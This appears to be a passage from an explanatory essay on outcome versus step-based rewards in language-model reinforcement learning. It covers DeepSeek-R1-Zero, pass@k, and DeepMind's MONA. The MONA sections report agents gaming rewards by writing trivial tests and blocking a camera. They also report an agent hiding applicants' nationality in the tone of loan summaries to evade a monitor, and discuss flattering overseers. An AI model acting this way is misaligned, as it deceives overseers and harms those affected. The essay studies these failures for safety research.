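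The MiRA web agent would be well suited to a direct test of withdrawing the subgoal reward, because its subgoals are optional and a checker already records which ones it reaches. Researchers could make three copies of a partly trained agent, then keep the reward for one, switch it off for another and fade it out for the third. They could also train a fourth agent that never had the reward. With equal training for all four, they could compare how many tasks each agent solves and how many of its successes skip a subgoal. About 40% of the MiRA agent's successes already appear to skip one, so alternative routes are probably still common enough for outcome reward to strengthen any that work better.

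## Does rewarding only the outcome free a language model from human strategies?

Present evidence suggests that rewarding only the outcome mostly does not free a language model from human strategies. Even without milestones, training starts from a model that learned to write by predicting human text, so it already has human ways of solving problems. Outcome reward makes some of those methods much more reliable, and in a few experiments models trained with it solved problems that they had previously failed dozens of times. There is much less evidence that it leads a language model to methods people don't use.

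### Why a language model can't start like AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because a game between two random players still has a winner. A language model that wrote at random would almost never earn a reward. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token answers, and almost all of them are gibberish.

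Training on human text solves this problem because the resulting base model, the model before reinforcement learning, makes attempts that are at least sensible. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this starting point a double-edged sword. It helps the model earn its first rewards, but an answer far from what the model normally writes is usually nonsense and earns nothing, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does. An unfamiliar method that works would earn the full outcome reward, but only if the model tries it.

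### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1-Zero to see how far a model could learn to reason without human examples. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". They therefore skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, and applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters.

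The reward had two equally weighted parts. One depended on whether the final answer was correct or a program passed its tests. The other depended on whether the model placed its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Training also included a small penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model. Guo and colleagues replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 updates, which let the model keep moving away from its starting point.

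R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer, and it learned to check its work and try alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when going back over a step.

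These habits are useful, but people have them too, and the base model had seen them in human writing. Its training text was 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with a large amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. In their early experiments, two smaller models barely improved on the AIME.

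Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up its habits from another AI system. To check, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It also improved, and clearly outperformed the version its developers had trained conventionally. This makes it unlikely that R1-Zero copied its habits from earlier reasoning models, but doesn't change how likely it is that it copied them from people.

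### Did skipping the human examples help?

DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, more conventionally. R1 first learned to imitate several thousand solutions written in a conversational, human style, then went through reinforcement learning, more imitation and a second round of reinforcement learning. If human-style examples limited what a model could learn, R1 should have performed worse than R1-Zero.

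| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematical olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site | 1,444 | 2,029 |

R1-Zero was better than R1 on the Chinese olympiad, about level on the AIME and far behind in programming. The examples hurt at first. After imitation alone, R1 scored only 59.0% on the AIME, but the first round of reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%. R1 had more stages of training and more data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples. It gives little support to the hypothesis that they impose lasting limits.

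Rewarding another human preference, for readable solutions, slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution, which made the solution hard to read, so for R1 Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the right language. Mixing languages may be the least human feature of R1-Zero's reasoning, although Guo and colleagues think it came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

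### Why DeepSeek gave up rewarding steps

Guo and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, using a second model to score them, and gave three reasons for abandoning the idea:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the scoring model, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

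They dropped step rewards because these took a lot of resources and were unreliable. They didn't argue that step rewards hold a model to human methods, and their hypothesis about human reasoning patterns was a reason for dropping worked examples. They add that their failure doesn't mean step rewards can't work. The second and third objections are also weaker for milestones that a simple rule can detect. Running a script shows whether it reproduces the tax bug, but judging a line in the middle of a proof may take an expert.

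DeepSeek had no more success with Monte Carlo tree search, AlphaGo's source of step-by-step guidance. There are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and when the team limited the number of continuations, the search could get stuck on poor solutions. They also struggled to train a network that could judge half-finished answers well enough to guide the search. R1-Zero therefore learns from the final result, as AlphaGo Zero did, but without the search that gave AlphaGo Zero a target for every move.

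### Hand-written contest strategies and o3

OpenAI compared human-designed procedures with learned ones in programming contests. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company describes o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model that it prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. People wrote the strategy that o1-ioi used during the contest:

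1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has written, and group together those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups by a learned quality score and by how their programs do on the tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

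With this strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. It would have scored 156 on average with 50 of its programs chosen at random. Without the subtasks, grouping or ranking, the later model o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
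| o1-ioi, with more training on programming | 1,807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full hand-written strategy | 2,214 |
| o3, without the strategy | 2,724 |

The hand-written strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, and o3 scored 510 points higher than that without it. This resembles the pattern in Richard Sutton's essay, where built-in knowledge helps until a more general method overtakes it. But o3 also had much more reinforcement learning, and the version tested on the olympiad problems had newer training data. OpenAI didn't test o3 with the hand-written strategy, so we can't tell whether it would have helped o3, hurt it or made no difference.

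People also still designed part of the procedure for o3. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem with the model and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. This selection rule is much simpler than o1-ioi's.

In the paper's example of a strategy that o3 discovered, the model writes a second program that is slow but obviously correct, then compares the two programs' outputs on small cases. o3 often does this when an answer is hard to verify. Human contestants do it too, and OpenAI notes that it partly repeats the strategy its engineers had written for o1-ioi.

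The comparison also provides little evidence about milestones, because the hand-written strategy controlled what o1-ioi did with its programs after training and was not part of its reward. OpenAI attributes o3's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't disclose the reward in the paper, so o3 isn't evidence of what outcome reward does alone.

Other researchers have still found hand-written strategies useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by grouping and ranking its programs and submitting them in rotation. They mention that companies with proprietary models have often claimed such results without disclosing their methods. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*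 (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems. Their tests on the 2025 and 2026 olympiads still used a human-designed procedure for generating and refining programs in rounds.

### Does outcome reward add abilities or only reliability?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and compared the share of problems that each solved at least once. Trained models were far ahead on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts their base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

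They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 updates, the model became two and a half times as likely to solve a test problem in a single attempt, and the share it could solve within 256 attempts barely fell. Most of that decline came later, when its single-attempt score was still rising on the training problems but had nearly levelled off on the test problems. By the end, it had practised each training problem about 29 times, so some of the decline may come from training for too long on too few problems.

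The same paper's results for six learning algorithms are also milder than its summary suggests. At 256 attempts, three of the six scored slightly above the base model on the test problems. On MATH500, an easier set, all six scored above it, by at most 1.2 points. These results fit the claim that training added very little to what the model could solve, but they don't support the stronger claim that training always reduces it.

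The results for individual problems are similar. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems that Yue and colleagues list, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

By contrast, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can gain new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger one, whereas current outcome-based training mostly selects among patterns the model already has.

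### What pass@k can and cannot show

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models after pretraining, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 63%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 70%.

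Researchers estimate pass@k by making n attempts at a problem, counting the c that succeed, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. Two successes in 256 attempts, for example, give a pass@64 of 44%.

One weakness of the measure as evidence about abilities is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. A base model reaches 100% on this set with 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would reach 99% with about 150.

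Yue and colleagues checked whether the models were just guessing by reading their solutions to the hardest grade-school maths problems each had solved. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found the same pattern in programming as in maths, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every programming test. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, although they checked only six or seven of the harder AIME problems for each model.

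A second weakness is that "can't solve" always means "didn't solve in k attempts". A language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any proof. Asking whether a model can solve a problem therefore only makes sense for a number of attempts that someone could realistically run.

Most importantly for the argument about milestones, pass@k doesn't measure which method a model uses. A model may score higher only because it carries out an old method more carefully, as Sun and colleagues' model did with its programming puzzles.

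To examine the methods more directly, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity, a score based on the average probability a model gives to each token, with lower scores for more predictable text. The trained model's solutions were among the more predictable ones for the base model, so Yue and colleagues infer that the base model already contained them.

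This inference is weaker than it looks, because one very unlikely step can barely change an average. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9. The solution's perplexity is then 1.11. If one token, the start of an unusual idea, instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13. The solution still looks ordinary, but the base model would need about a million tries to produce that token. The measurement also covered only two problems.

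A better test would sort successful solutions by method and ask specialists which methods are new. Original mathematics would suit this test, but experts would have to judge the method as well as the result, because a model may prove an open theorem by combining published techniques. The developer would also have to disclose how the model was trained. If it had also learned from step-level rewards or human proofs, a new method wouldn't show what a model can find when trained on outcome rewards alone.

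### Answers from later experiments

One response to Yue and colleagues is that they trained their models for too short a time. The best-known version of this argument is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves. But that range shrank in Yue and colleagues' own longer run, so longer training is evidently not enough without the careful control.

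*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how a model might lose the ability to solve some problems during training. These are mostly problems that the base model solves very rarely. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and makes 8 attempts on each of 29 training passes, there is a 79% chance that all of them fail. Nothing then reinforces the rare solution, and learning from other problems can make it even rarer.

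Zhou's remedy is to train without a penalty on problems the base model solves often enough, and to penalize the model for moving away from the base model on the others. In three training runs, this gave higher scores than ordinary GRPO both on a single attempt and on many. Yue and colleagues had applied a small penalty of this kind to every problem, and it made pass@128 much worse, so it seems to matter a great deal which problems the penalty applies to. The remedy protects methods the base model already has but doesn't supply new ones.

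Cai and colleagues extended the range of problems their models could solve, but only with help from a teacher. Ordinary outcome-based training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. Their own method first has the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find problems at the edge of its ability. They then give it worked solutions to 20 of these, continue with GRPO, and repeat the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points.

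Cai and colleagues' method still rewards only the final answer, so it didn't need milestones. But the new patterns came from the teacher, which a person had instructed to explore several paths, reflect on its work and check that its reasoning was coherent. Those instructions describe how a careful person would reason.

The best evidence that outcome reward can add abilities on its own comes from agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Zhai and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only correct answers, and then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions of each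 type.

| Questions | Solved before training | Solved after training | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Maths, not included in training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

The gains are small. In the maths row, three problems changed in each direction although the agent hadn't trained on maths, which suggests how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to practice. On the questions with searches in sequence, five gains and one loss could easily be chance, because six coin tosses come out at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Both types of search together give ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

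Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions. Among the questions that required searches in sequence, this copy failed seven that the base model could solve and solved three that the base model couldn't. On those questions, human-made demonstrations narrowed what the agent could do and outcome reward didn't, as we would expect if DeepSeek's hypothesis were right.

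However, Zhai and colleagues found no new strategies when they examined how the trained agent was succeeding. The agent had gained abilities because reinforcement learning made it more likely to use the base model's strategies that tended to lead to a right answer. Most of the improvement came from making better use of what it found, and little from searching for different things.

Clay and colleagues argue that the base model limits what a model can learn only when rewards are rare, and that sufficiently detailed feedback can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. They tested this only on simple tasks with one right answer. If outcome reward can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, a designer may have to reward intermediate steps to teach it a method it never tries. Such milestones would widen the model's range of strategies rather than narrow it, provided the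 designer can describe the steps without knowing the whole method.

Clay and colleagues also discuss a finding that shows that a higher score may mean little. Rewards assigned at random can improve the maths scores of some Qwen models, the family that Yue and colleagues used in most of their maths tests, even though such rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Clay and colleagues explain that when a model trains on a narrow set of maths problems, its most common answers get the most reward by chance, and those answers are often correct if the model is already good at maths.

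### Starting without human text

The most direct way to remove the influence of human text is to train without it. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do this. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to scientific ideas through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation.

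Huang and Lin wrote for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first funding round, and they report no results. They say Silver is proving that agents can develop non-human strategies in this way, but their evidence is his earlier work on games. They credit removing human training data with raising AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000, but AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games, had already made most of that gain.

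The plan needs a source of early success, which human text provided for language models. An agent that has to discover language or physics has no equally weak opponent to beat, so its early success can't come from that either. Huang and Lin say that the superlearner will learn in "a world built to teach it", so people will decide what that world contains and what earns reward there. They don't describe either, so the superlearner could still have human-designed milestones or practice on tasks in an order that people chose.

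If an agent learned from outcomes alone, its strategies would be easier to interpret than R1-Zero's. When R1-Zero checks its work, nobody can say how much of the habit came from reward and how much from the human writing it was trained on. An agent that had never seen human text could develop the same habit, but it would have to discover it on its own.

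## When is it an advantage to hold an agent to strategies people recognise?

An agent that learns from outcomes alone may find a route that its designers would reject. In the bug-fixing example, outcome reward favours rolling back the latest change, but the tests check only the tax. If that change also closed a security hole, the rollback would reopen it, and the shop's owners would probably prefer to limit the agent to the careful method, even though it succeeds less often.

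Holding an agent to strategies people recognise helps most when the reward misses something important and people can't tell from the result that anything went wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents had reached real systems during tests or training by routes nobody had authorised, although that alone doesn't show that outcome reward was the cause.

### Approval in place of outcomes

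The most direct proposal for such a cap is Google DeepMind's MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). MONA aims to keep an agent to strategies that human experts can understand, deliberately setting the ceiling that Silver and Sutton complain of. Other research tries to widen the range of strategies people can understand by helping them judge more of what an agent does.

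Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s with the highest

r(s, a) + expected later reward

so an early action gets credit for what follows from it. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, and it must not depend on what happens next. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training reinforces the plan only if the overseer judges its steps promising.

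In the building with the unused door, each step away from the exit multiplies the exit's value by 0.9. After one step on the human route, the exit is 9 steps away, so an overseer who knows that route gives the step an approval of 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The room behind the door is 4 steps from the exit. If the overseer looks inside and sees the way out, they give that step 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the agent learns the shortcut. If they mistake the room for a dead end and give it zero, the agent keeps to the human route. With potential-based shaping, the reward at the exit could eventually correct this mistake, but with MONA it can't, because that reward never counts towards the decision to open the door.

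### Three environments with a flaw in the reward

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both agents received the same rewards for the same steps and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, which a fixed copy of the model scored for validity and correctness. It then wrote a program, which was scored by the share of those tests it passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. Suppose the model can write either demanding or trivial tests, all of them correct, and its program passes 60% of the demanding tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the first step is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for demanding tests and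 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones. Under MONA, it is 0.1 for both.

The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. Often the correct answer was the same for every test, so a program could pass by always returning that answer. The agent earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

The tie at 0.1 raises the question of why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too. Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, about this in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025). Lindner said that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests somewhat higher scores, although its instructions were about correctness, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers this bias realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten near-identical tests odd. But it means the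 good result depended partly on the overseer's bias towards thorough tests.

In the second environment, the model handled invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A decision that matched the rewarded one earned 1 and any other earned −1, so the best score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

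The ordinary agent scored higher than that and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4.

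The third environment is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for twice the reward. The approval came from a policy that does the task as intended. An agent that optimised one step at a time with this approval pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over more steps began to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely optimise over more steps. An agent that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so after it was retrained with MONA.

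Farquhar and colleagues deliberately put the flaw into each environment, and they built none of the three around a good strategy that the overseer would fail to recognise. The experiments are therefore good evidence that MONA can keep an agent from adopting an unwanted strategy, but they can't measure how much it limits the discovery of good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise.

### How much discovery does approval cost?

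Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to make some good strategies harder to learn. They write that AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. They advise against training today's systems with MONA, since people can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. They intend it for much more capable systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

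An agent held to strategies people recognise may lose less performance than the Go example suggests, because people can recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had. Lindner gives the example of a student's research proposal that he finds excellent but would never have come up with. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the result an expert would achieve after it, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Unlike an imitator, which copies the expert's choice, the agent compares every available action, including ones the expert wouldn't have considered. The proof assumes that the approval is accurate, which a real overseer can't guarantee.

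Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that even the 37th move was beyond what a human overseer could approve. Lee thought hard about it, and the commentators seemed to see some sense in it. Filan says that some openings introduced by Go programs look bad until one plays out about ten more moves, but a typical game lasts about 200. An overseer who looked ten moves ahead could therefore approve many moves that no person would have proposed. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur, which Lindner called a great proposal. The experiment would measure how much performance is lost by holding an agent to strategies people recognise, which the three environments do not measure.

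How much performance an agent loses when held to strategies people recognise seems to depend mostly on the overseer's foresight. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares models trained with different rewards on a task whose best long-run plan is known. Outcome reward produced behaviour closest to that plan, and adding a potential-based reward kept it close. A reward for immediate progress, optimised one step at a time, taught the model a short-sighted procedure that considered only the value of the next piece of information. MONA also optimises one step at a time, so it would probably have the same weakness without an overseer who looks ahead.

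Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the camera environment with approval from two simple learned classifiers. One estimated the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of blocking the camera, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never gamed the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original team's agent, which had perfect approval. Heath's run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may just have needed more training. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to game the reward, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

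### The earlier case for judging the process

Before MONA, DeepMind researchers had argued for judging an agent's steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school maths problems and had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. One solution said that a man who changes his mask six times a day "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total. The best model trained without human solutions and rewarded only for final answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer. For the best model trained with rewards for correct steps, the figure was 3.8%.

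The human starting point may have contributed more to this difference than the step rewards did. The model with step rewards had first learned to imitate human solutions, and another model with that start, rewarded only for final answers, had a mistake rate of 3.7%. Both also used a learned scorer to choose among 96 attempts. The raters often disagreed as well, so the 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both had to see a mistake and rise to 22.8% if only one did.

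Uesato and colleagues' safety argument doesn't depend on these figures. An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could get more reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users judge each action separately, an action that changes their preferences gets no extra reward for the later effects of that change, so training doesn't encourage the nudge.

The MONA experiments have since shown that this protection requires more than rewards for steps. The ordinary agents also received a score for their tests or a penalty for mentioning nationality, but they still learned the unwanted strategies because reward from the second step also reinforced their actions in the first. Even step rewards that needed fewer resources and were more reliable than the ones DeepSeek abandoned wouldn't have prevented this.

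### What milestones leave open

Milestone rewards have the same gap, so they are a weak safety measure. With the original bonuses, an agent could open the faulty file, reproduce the fault and then roll back the change anyway. It would collect both bonuses and still pass the tests 80% of the time, for an average reward of 1.3, which is more than the careful method earns.

Designers also can't assume that familiar strategies are acceptable. People write easy tests for their own code and have disguised discrimination as financial judgement, so restricting the agents to human strategies would not have excluded either behaviour. Both were excluded because the overseer had no reason to prefer those steps and later rewards couldn't make up for that.

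Under MONA, an agent has less room to cheat between checks, but it can still cheat within a single step. In the programming environment, it sometimes did so by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty on long programs. They argue that people can detect such tricks more easily within one step than across many, and that each step should be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

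### Can the overseer be fooled?

A MONA agent still has an incentive to win approval for its current step by any means that works, including flattery. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human feedback can increase people's approval of incorrect answers, even in programming.

A mistaken overseer can also approve the start of a long harmful plan. Filan raised a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo about an AI system writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda. Lindner accepts that MONA would reward this, but he thinks training is unlikely to find such plans, because their first steps usually look strange and earn less approval than honest ones.

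More knowledge doesn't always make an overseer safer. Filan points out that an overseer who can't see where a plan leads has no reason to approve it, and one who sees everything will reject it. The danger comes from an overseer who can tell that the plan will succeed but not how. Lindner thinks a person imagining the future would rarely be in this position, but agrees that a prediction market could be. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of judging a step, roughly from safest to least safe.

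| How the overseer judges a step | Strategies the agent can learn | How an unwanted plan could get through |
|---|---|---|
| By whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Those the overseer could carry out | The overseer misjudges the step |
| By predicting how useful it will be to the agent | Those the overseer can follow, even if unable to devise them | The step looks more useful than it is |
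| By asking a prediction market or a research team | Those the predictors understand | The predictors foresee success but don't report how it comes about |
| By finishing the task in a simulation | Those that work in the overseer's hands | The step steers the overseer into completing the plan |
| By watching the agent finish the task | Almost any that earn reward | As in ordinary reinforcement learning |

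They tested a version of the fourth method with loans. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, although it was still optimising one step at a time. The methods further down the table allow more discovery because their approval depends more on the real outcome, but this also allows unwanted plans to return.

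Random mistakes in approval seem less serious. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues added heavy noise to the approval and could still choose how many steps to optimise over so that the agent performed well without gaming. But when an agent has learned what persuades its overseer, the overseer's mistakes all favour the agent, and the noise didn't imitate that.

### Would prohibitions cost less?

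A designer who knows which routes are harmful can forbid them and leave the rest open. If the shop forbids rollbacks, the bug-fixing agent can still discover any other repair, including one that no programmer would have found promising. With MONA, the agent could learn that repair only if the overseer saw some merit in it. Forbidding only the harmful routes therefore prevents much less discovery than MONA does.

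Restricting an agent works best where dangerous actions are few and well understood. Farquhar and colleagues mention agents that manage data centres and can act freely within fixed limits. General computer work is harder to restrict because it usually offers many ways to reach the same result. For example, an agent that can't use the rollback command could retype the old lines.

How a restriction is enforced also matters, because blocking an action makes it unavailable, while a penalty discourages only what the monitor can detect. When the loan agent was penalised for mentioning nationality, it learned to use nationality without mentioning it. Uesato and colleagues had warned in 2022 that penalties work only for tampering that people can detect, and may fix the most noticeable problems while leaving subtler ones. Farquhar and colleagues add that correcting an agent after the fact assumes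 that people can find a fix and replace the agent before it causes serious damage.

For current systems, the MONA paper recommends trying better monitoring before MONA, which fits the case for prohibiting harmful strategies when people can name them. MONA is meant for harmful strategies that people can neither name nor detect. None of these studies compared how many good unfamiliar strategies agents found under prohibitions and under MONA on the same task.
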